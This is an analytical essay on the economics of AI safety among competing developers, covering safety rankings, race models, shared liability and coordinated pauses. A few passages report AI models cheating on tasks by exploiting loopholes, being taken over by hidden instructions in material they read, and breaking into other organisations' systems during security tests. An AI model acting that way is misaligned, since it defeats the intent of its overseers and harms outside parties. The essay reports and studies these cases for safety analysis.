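| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 million |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | no comparable estimate |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | no comparable estimate |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | F | 0.62 million |
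| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no comparable estimate |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no comparable estimate |

The compute estimates come from Epoch AI. Among the five American companies, the two with the least compute also have the lowest safety scores, which fits the third premise. Anthropic, however, ranks first for safety but only third for compute. With only five companies, the two rankings would agree this closely about one time in nine even if safety had nothing to do with compute.

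Changes over time fit the premise less well. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, although SpaceX's computing capacity almost tripled in the year to September 2026. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though a company that can pay for data centres on that scale can afford one. Z.ai is a far smaller business than Alibaba but has almost the same score. Money may make safety work easier, but priorities seem to explain much of the difference between developers.

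The Future of Life Institute's scores are also a doubtful measure of how careful companies are. Companies control most of the evidence, so the graders cannot easily tell a careless company from a secretive one. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey, and returning it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy as much as careful practice. The most serious omission for a weakest-link argument is security. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it.

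Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that the safety start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing its task, and another measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads.

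| | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Falling for hidden instructions within 15 attacks | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. But the most vulnerable model in the second test came from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money cannot explain its result. Google ranked best on one test and among the worst on the other, with a different model in each. The weakest-link model assigns each company a single level of care, so it leaves out such differences. A cheap model that millions of people use may matter more than the flagship on which its developer focused most of its safety work.

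The 2026 intrusions are even harder to reconcile with the third premise. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These two companies have the highest safety scores, and neither is poor. Their scores are based on evidence collected up to 3 June, before the intrusions became known in July.

Leaders may report more failures partly because they have the most capable models and run more dangerous experiments on them. A leader that runs six times as many such experiments as a laggard, with a third of the failure rate, will have twice as many failures. Leaders may also be better at noticing failures and more willing to report them, so a lack of reports from other companies is weak evidence that they had no failures.

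"Least careful" and "poorest" should be separate categories. If the weakest link is a poor developer that would do more if it could, money or tools will help. They are unlikely to make a rich developer with other priorities more careful. A leader that is careful but exposed needs to improve its own containment.

### Sharing tools with rivals

Leading developers can help their rivals with safety, though they do not normally send them money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to help, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, and pooling compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. Pooling compute comes closest to A's payment for C's safety work, and Felstead says one of its purposes is to support smaller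 laboratories.

A shared tool works by lowering the laggard's costs. Suppose A gives C software that halves the cost of each unit of safety. In the wide gap, C still spends 2.5 units but now gets 5 units of safety, and A and B match it. A would be willing to spend up to about 9 units to develop the tool, even if A had no use for it. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) show in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* that even when contributors don't know each other's costs, lowering just one player's likely costs benefits everyone in the best equilibrium.

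The existing channels may not reach the companies that most need help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs an information-sharing arrangement and a fund for independent safety research. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four highest-scoring developers in the safety index are all represented, but none of the five lowest are. The fund pays outside researchers, whose work helps everybody if they publish it, but it doesn't pay for a lagging developer's own testing or security.

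Competition law may discourage closer cooperation. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead examines whether safety collaboration might limit output, fix prices, divide markets or spread commercially sensitive information. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination they permit. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from collaborating, even if they would win.

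The antitrust risk depends on the kind of help. A leader that publishes a testing tool for anyone to use has made no agreement with its rivals, while an agreement to delay a model looks much more like a limit on output. But the help that carries the least antitrust risk is also unconditional, so the recipient can use the savings to go faster. A leader that required matching safety work in return would get more safety for its money, but it would also be making a deal with a competitor.

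### Making rivals liable for one another

A small developer that causes an enormous accident cannot pay for the damage. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its compute, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal copies American guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

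The scheme would give the other developers a reason to care about the weakest one. Suppose an accident at C would cost its victims 50 units. C has only 10 units to pay them, so A and B owe the remaining 40. They split it in proportion to their size, with A paying 26.7 and B paying 13.3. C could cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5% by spending 2 units.

| Expected saving from C's precaution | A | B | C | Total |
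|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone is liable | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared residual liability | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

C will not take the precaution alone, because it costs 2 units and saves C only half a unit. Under shared liability, the precaution saves the three developers 2.5 units in total, so they gain if they split the cost. No single developer saves enough to pay for it all, so they would still have to reach an agreement. Friedman expects companies to negotiate safety standards, outside audits and mutual insurance for this purpose, and suggests that the law include an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt.

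One objection is that C might become more careless if others will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after C has exhausted its own funds. C then loses everything it has with or without the scheme, and the scheme shifts the rest of the loss from the victims to C's rivals.

A harder problem is that a formula based on compute, model size and revenue would reflect a company's size more than its care. A large company with excellent safeguards would pay more than a small reckless one. Its rivals would have a reason to watch it, but it would get no discount for its own good conduct. The formula would need some measure of care, and the disagreement between the index and the tracker suggests that one would be hard to find. It would also be hard to collect from DeepSeek or Mistral under an American statute. Even the whole industry might not have enough money to cover the worst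 disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Minimum standards and small developers

A legal minimum can help even when it forces nobody to do more than they would like. In the narrow-gap case, requiring everybody to contribute at least 7.75 units eliminates every equilibrium except the best one. Voluntary agreements may not go much further, since Arce and Sandler cite research suggesting that treaties that achieve little are the most likely to be agreed.

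In the wide gap, the same rule would take more than three quarters of C's endowment. C might well close, and if its model disappeared too, A and B would be safer. Lawmakers usually want to spare small companies this burden, and Illinois's SB 315 exempts them through a size threshold. The index lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

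Under the strict weakest-link rule, a safety requirement that exempts the smallest developer does not raise the common level of safety. Suppose a law requires 7.5 units from every developer with more than 20 units of resources. In the wide-gap case, the law applies to A and B but not to C, which still contributes 2.5. The common level stays at 2.5, and A and B waste 5 units each. Under the harmonic mean, their extra work would raise the common level, but by less than the same amount of extra work by C.

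An exemption makes sense if small developers' models are too weak to cause a disaster, but a size threshold measures capability only indirectly. Friedman warns that a rule based on a fixed number of model parameters could soon miss dangerous systems, as new designs achieve the same capabilities with fewer parameters. Revenue is a worse guide, because a company can release a powerful model for free and earn almost nothing from it.

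A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the weakest-link argument better, though somebody would have to test the models of developers that fall below the current limits. If a small developer turned out to have a dangerous model, the law could combine a minimum standard with help to meet it. In the wide-gap case, if A paid for C's 7.5 units of safety work, C could meet the standard and still keep all of its 10 units, and A would be better off than with no standard and no payment.

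## When extra resources go to safety and when they go to speed

Every prediction so far is based on the assumptions that a richer developer gives at least as much to safety as a poorer one and that the resources it keeps harm nobody. But developers use the resources they keep largely for capability work, the research and training that make their models more powerful. This work can create the danger that safety work reduces, and it can take profit from rivals. Extra wealth can therefore pay for more safety work and still leave everyone in more danger.

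### Private use that harms others

A short payoff expression includes both effects:

payoff = G/(G + X) × x/X

*G* is all developers' combined safety work, *X* is their combined capability work, and *x* is one developer's capability work. The first fraction is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out everyone's profits, and the second is the developer's share of a fixed prize. A developer that moves a unit of work from safety to capability increases its share at its rivals' expense and makes disaster more likely for all of them.

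A developer that does both safety and capability work does best when x/(X − x) = G/X, where x is its own capability work, X is total capability work and G is total safety work. In the narrow-gap case, A, B and C all do both, and each does a third of the capability work, so total safety work is half as large as total capability work.

| | Safety work | Capability work | Chance of avoiding disaster |
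|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3% |
| Wide gap | 41.5 | 58.5 | 41.5% |
| Wide gap, A has 5 more units | 43.9 | 61.1 | 41.8% |
| Wide gap, C has 5 more units | 40.3 | 64.7 | 38.4% |

These figures are illustrative. The formula makes disaster far too likely, so only the direction of the changes matters.

If all three developers had twice the resources, they would do twice as much work on both safety and speed, and the chance of avoiding disaster would stay the same. In the voluntary provision game, by contrast, doubling everyone's resources doubles the public good and makes everyone better off.

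The effect of extra wealth also depends on who gets it. In the wide-gap case, C spends all 10 of its units on capability and would spend 5 more the same way. A and B would then each move about half a unit from safety to capability to protect their shares, so total safety work would fall. In the voluntary provision game, C would also keep all 5 extra units, but A and B would be no worse off.

The wide gap is safer than the narrow one here because C has too few resources to compete hard, so A and B face less pressure. This result depends on the prize being fixed and on C's capability work being no more dangerous than A's.

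### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

In the expression above, safety and capability grow in step, so general enrichment changes nothing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let them grow at different rates. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

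*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly each responds to more compute. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax", or how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A safety level of 4 means odds of four to one that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance. Every developer loses something if a disaster happens.

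Cheaper compute is this model's closest equivalent to extra wealth for everyone. When developers are identical, it makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both one half, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a developer doubles the compute it puts into both safety and speed. If θ is one half, the odds of safety improve by 19%. If θ is 2, they worsen by 29%, even though the developer puts twice as much compute into safety. The developer could offset this by giving safety a larger share of its compute, but in the equilibria that Jensen and colleagues calculate, developers don't increase that share enough.

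They note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. This gap is serious because the effect of cheaper compute in their model depends on how the two compare.

Subsidizing one developer also changes the competition. In one example, the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same compute, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for the recipient. When the safety tax is high, subsidizing the laggard narrows the gap, and both developers cut back on safety to get ahead. Subsidizing the leader is better, because a leader less threatened by its rival can put more into safety. At the highest safety taxes, giving no subsidy is best. A leader that gives a laggard money to strengthen the weakest link may therefore make both less careful.

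When the safety tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better than helping the leader. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety even when they are close, whereas subsidizing the leader would push the laggard to cut corners. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better unless θ is below −1, meaning that more powerful systems are much easier to make safe.

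A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. However, a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If more powerful models were worth more even without a rival, the subsidised developer would still have a reason to hurry.

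Subsidizing the developer that fears disaster more can also backfire, because its rival may cut safety by more than the subsidized developer adds. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many parameter values, mostly with two developers, but did not prove them mathematically. In their model, developers also cannot enter or leave the market.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that developers who fall behind take less care over safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe step 1.5 times as long. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe step more often than those who were ahead. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support the preregistered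 hypotheses. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment did not test how people treat a danger they share with their rivals.

### How the number of rivals changes the effect

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

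Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer only if the number of firms is below a critical level, where AGI's arrival has positive expected value for them. Above that level the expected value is negative, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda told her employer, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support them so they can pursue both safety and capability.

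A model with its own, simpler formulas shows why the effect might change direction. Each of *N* developers has *R* units of resources and puts a share *f* of them into speed and the rest into safety. Each developer reaches AGI at a rate of *fR* per period, and *f* is also the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. The first developer to reach AGI gains 1 if the AGI is safe, and every developer loses 1 if it causes a disaster. Developers discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. The expected value of AGI's arrival to each developer is (1 − *f*)/*N* − *f*.

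| Developers | Chance that AGI causes disaster, R = 1 | Chance that AGI causes disaster, R = 10 | Value of arrival to each, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −0.14 |

When developers have more resources, AGI arrives sooner whatever any one of them does. With two developers, its arrival is beneficial on average. Because it is already close, each has less to gain by hurrying and puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With five developers, its arrival is harmful on average, but holding back now delays it less, so they become less cautious and concentrate on winning.

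The critical number of developers in this small model is 2 + 1/d, where *d* is each developer's loss from a disaster divided by the value of the prize. If the loss is a fifth of the prize's value, the critical number is seven. If the loss is ten times the prize's value, the critical number is 2.1, so extra resources make AGI more dangerous in any industry with three or more developers. The exact formula depends on the assumptions, but the size of the loss matters as much as the number of developers.

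Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe resources per firm as a single quantity, which suggests that their firms are identical. If so, their results concern how rich developers are and how many there are, but do not predict what happens when one developer becomes richer than another.

More competitors do not always mean more danger, however. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger is greatest with two rivals. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the least restricted version determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. All developers end up choosing the same level of restriction, which depends only on the developer that values winning most. A developer that stayed stricter than its rivals would become less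 competitive without making anyone safer.

In one of Polborn's examples, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. Under one assumption about how strongly looser restrictions affect who wins, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 4.5% with five. The chance is lower with more developers because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a developer that causes a catastrophe loses just as much. These figures are for the best equilibria, but maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too.

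Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, again finds that more laboratories make each one race harder. Each laboratory in that model adds its own part of the total hazard, so with three equal laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the hazard that would be added if all of them sped up. In Polborn's model, a developer that moves ahead of the rest raises the danger for everyone by itself, so it has more reason to hesitate. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the most reckless system or adds up across all systems.

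The developers in Polborn's model also have no budgets, because loosening restrictions costs nothing. Making the careful developers richer would not help unless it changed how much the most eager developer wanted to win.

### Racing when the expected value is negative

A developer may join a race even if it expects the race to leave it worse off, because staying out could be worse still. In the small model, with five developers and R = 10, each expects to lose 0.13 by racing, after discounting. If one stopped its capability work while the other four carried on, it would expect to lose 0.26, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of winning.

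Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the argument with two players who can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Their payoffs are:

leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

Here *V* is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is each player's loss from a disaster, *I* is the cost of deploying and *s* is the follower's share of the prize. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It cancels out when a player compares leading with following, so a worse disaster does not discourage deployment.

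Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Each player loses 100 in a disaster, the leader loses 10 by deploying AGI either way, and the follower gets nothing if AGI is safe. Leading is then better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If each player lost 200 in a disaster, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 62.5.

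The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan's follower still faces the risk if it waits, because its rival deploys an equally risky system. If both players waited, neither would face the risk for now, and at a value of 30 both would prefer this to deploying. The cost of disaster matters again if one player's waiting makes the other more likely to wait.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can see when a rival stops advancing. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops. If each sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends at or before a definite level of technology. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a similar model, in which equally advanced firms pause when their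 capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle.

Tan also assumes the winner takes almost everything. With the same numbers, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40% of the prize, because both thresholds then equal 62.5. Developers currently divide the market more evenly than Tan's players do. Of the three with AI revenue figures, the largest has about half. Tan's argument therefore describes the present race less well, though a developer that expects AGI to end this division of the market may still behave as Tan predicts.

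Concern for safety can make a developer hurry. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deploying first reduces the player's expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The player would then prefer to lead at any positive value of AGI, and a worse disaster would strengthen that preference. Extra money for a developer that thinks its own AGI is safer could therefore go to speed, even if the developer cares a great deal about safety.

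### When extra wealth makes AI safer

Extra wealth is most likely to reduce danger when the developer that receives it has little to gain by going faster, perhaps because its rivals are few or far behind, or because companies that come second will still do well. The extra resources must also improve safety faster than the added capability makes safety harder to achieve. In Jensen and colleagues' model with identical developers, this requires θ to be below α/β.

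Restricting extra resources to safety work only partly solves the problem. If C receives 5 extra units in the wide gap and can use them only for safety, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 41.5% to 41.8%, whereas it falls to 38.4% if C can use them freely. The gain is small because A and B respond by moving about 2.5 units from safety to capability. To keep more of the benefit, whoever funded C would also have to stop A and B from cutting their safety work.

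Extra resources for safety may achieve little if capability work continues at the same pace. In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories race with 5% of their compute in safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring each to put 25% into safety lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of compute for capability research, set at the level best for the three together, lowers it to 4.1%, because safety research has much longer to catch up.

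The 75% comes from another group's scenario and is not an estimate of the real danger, so the three percentages are useful mainly for comparison. Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and the common limit to the contest for the prize. While that contest is intense, a developer has a strong reason to spend extra compute on speed unless something else prevents it.

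## What a capability lead does to a developer's willingness to slow down

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first. If its best model is six months ahead of its nearest rival's and it spends two of those months on extra testing, it is still four months ahead, provided the rival keeps its old pace. Because everyone benefits from the testing and only the leader loses time to it, this kind of restraint is a contribution to a public good, made in lead time instead of compute or money.

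Lead time is an unusual endowment because only the leader has any, and each month the leader gives up brings the laggard a month closer. The effect of slowing down also depends on which developer does it, rather than on their combined restraint. If the danger comes from the most capable model, slowing down alone improves safety only if the leader does it, and only until the laggard catches up. After that, both have to hold back, and the less patient developer determines how far the technology advances, as with a weakest-link good.

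Economists' models differ on whether a longer lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a lead is worth.

### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple formula to express the idea that a developer can use a lead in capability to take more safety precautions. The technical report became a journal article in 2016, and later models of AI races often start from it.

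Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. The "enmity" *e* is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

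If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is:

s = Δ/e, and never more than 1,

where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must choose a level of safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ. It then gets at most s − Δ, whereas it gets (1 − e)s if it stays behind. The leader can afford more precautions until these two amounts are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. Beyond that point, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners and winning.

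With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 would reduce that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 would eliminate it. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

The example gives the three imaginary developers' resources but not their capabilities, so suppose that each unit of resources provides one unit of capability, that complete safety reduces a developer's capability by 100 units, and that enmity is 0.5. In the narrow-gap case, A leads B by 3 units, so A's level of safety is (3/100)/0.5, or 6%. In the wide-gap case, A leads B by 30 units, so its level of safety is 60%. C doesn't affect A's level of safety in either case, because only the runner-up threatens the leader.

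The leader can also become safer without a longer lead if the runner-up has less to lose. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Suppose the firms promise half, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donates it. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.47. Both gain because disaster becomes much less likely.

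Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. They also suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone.

### A race without a finish line

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader uses its lead to work on safety and still wins. But a company that sells access to its models earns money from its lead every day, and earns less as rivals catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) analyses a race of this kind.

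At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change. Here *g* is the speed of progress in safety research and institutions, not a developer's contribution to a public good.

No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk tends to grow the further the firm is above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

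A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model that is too capable for current safety methods stays dangerous until those methods catch up. If the leader is 0.2 units above the safety level and *g* is 0.5, a pause has to last 0.4 units of time to remove the danger.

The paper compares two patterns, "racing" and "pacing". Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, the laggard races until it draws level. The leader may race a little further, but it then pauses, or advances only as fast as safety does, while the laggard catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the same rate as safety. Pacing can't start if safety is too far behind, because the leader then prefers to keep racing. By pausing, it would give up too much growth and remain exposed to disaster for a long time.

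Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would give a race starting from the safety level the same value as it has under the actual, changing rate.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they cannot pace permanently |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or pace |
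| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The cutoffs reflect what a firm gives up by slowing down. Racing adds capability faster than pacing does, by 1 − g per unit of time. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows by only α − β for every unit of capability they both add, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If they chose together, they would race only when the hazard was below (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α for each unit and still bears the loss from the rival's progress, so slowing down is worthwhile only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

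In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. The leader starts exactly at the safety level, 0.1 units ahead of the laggard.

| What the leader does | What the laggard does | Leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | Always races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the laggard catches up, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |
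| Paces until the laggard catches up, then keeps pacing | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

The last payoff is a calculation from the paper's formulas. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the laggard always races, but raises it by about 7% if the laggard starts pacing once it draws level. The leader's willingness to slow down therefore depends on what it expects the laggard to do once the lead is gone.

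A longer lead makes this leader less willing to slow down, because it has to wait longer for the benefits of a joint slowdown and gives up a larger advantage in the meantime. With the same numbers, once the lead exceeds about 0.29 units, the leader earns more by racing forever than by pacing until the laggard catches up, even if the laggard would then cooperate. But when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety level prefers pacing to racing forever, no matter how long its lead is.

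This is the opposite of what the formula Δ/e predicts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead only helps a developer finish first, so the leader loses nothing by using up the part of its lead that it doesn't need to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead itself brings in profit. Present-day developers seem closer to the second case, since they compete for customers every month. But a developer that expects one breakthrough to decide everything may treat its lead as a safety margin and gladly use it up.

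Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by staying safe. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Safety research that somebody else pays for can therefore make a developer more willing to hold back, whereas in the voluntary provision game it leads a developer to contribute less. But if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when *g* is close to 1.

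These firms care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also considered the public's losses. With more than two firms, the leader would presumably have to expect all its serious rivals to cooperate, which is a demanding condition.

### Secret models and known gaps

A joint slowdown requires each firm to be able to see whether the other is complying. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time *L*. A firm that breaks the slowdown can race for time *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L.

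The delay doesn't matter when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, where pacing always fails, or above the upper one, where pacing works with any delay. Between the cutoffs, pacing may work only if the delay is short enough. For example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the safety level, and the other numbers unchanged, pacing works if the delay *L* is at most about 0.61 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. They mention METR, which tests AI models and could report on a developer's unreleased work.

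In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the teams' capabilities are random, and knowing more about them can make disaster more likely. The following figures come from applying their formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1, capability between 0 and 2 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5, capability between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
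| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. If it knows only its own capability, it cuts corners when that capability is low. It is safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rivals', but a developer can hardly avoid knowing how good its own models are. The practical choice is therefore between the last two rows, where teams know either their own capability alone or their rivals' as well, and which is safer depends on the model's parameters.

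The effect of a lead also depends on luck. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Their players are states that compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. A small lead improves a state's chances more when the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*, is higher. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, the chance of winning is 62% when *m* is 5 and 88% when *m* is 20.

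Revealing the gap makes states compete less if they are far apart and cut back sharply on safety if they are close. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Nobody has measured how decisive the competition among AI developers is. It doesn't look very decisive at present, since several companies with different models each earn billions of dollars, and low decisiveness is a reason to favour openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer and its remaining problems become clearer. If so, an arrangement for sharing capability results that reduces danger now could increase it later.

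A state can also be wrong about whether it is ahead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States couldn't use its lead to slow down because it didn't know it had one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this and several other cases to illustrate their model, but the cases are weak evidence for it because each has many possible explanations.

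The same paper finds free-riding when the loser's safety matters too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Suppose the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally towards avoiding a disaster, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability. Each state then chooses a level of safety 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, assuming it wasn't already at the maximum, because part of the benefit now goes to a rival it doesn't want to help. A leader confident of winning may still be careful, but it can't take the precautions its rival neglects.

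### When the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't

A leader's willingness to slow down isn't enough for a joint pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models states, here competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing.

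Each state either pauses or races, and the winner builds the technology. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Racing gives a state a small advantage over a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Each state pauses when *C* is above one of two thresholds, depending on whether its rival pauses or races.

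The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas, with moderate uncertainty about who will win and a prize that goes entirely to the winner.

| Leader's capability lead | Leader pauses if *C* is above | Laggard pauses if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 if rival pauses, 2.16 if rival races | 0.76 if rival pauses, 2.16 if rival races |
| 0.2 | 0 if rival pauses, 0.70 if rival races | 1.57 if rival pauses, 3.63 if rival races |
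| 0.4 | 0 in both cases | 2.10 if rival pauses, 4.58 if rival races |

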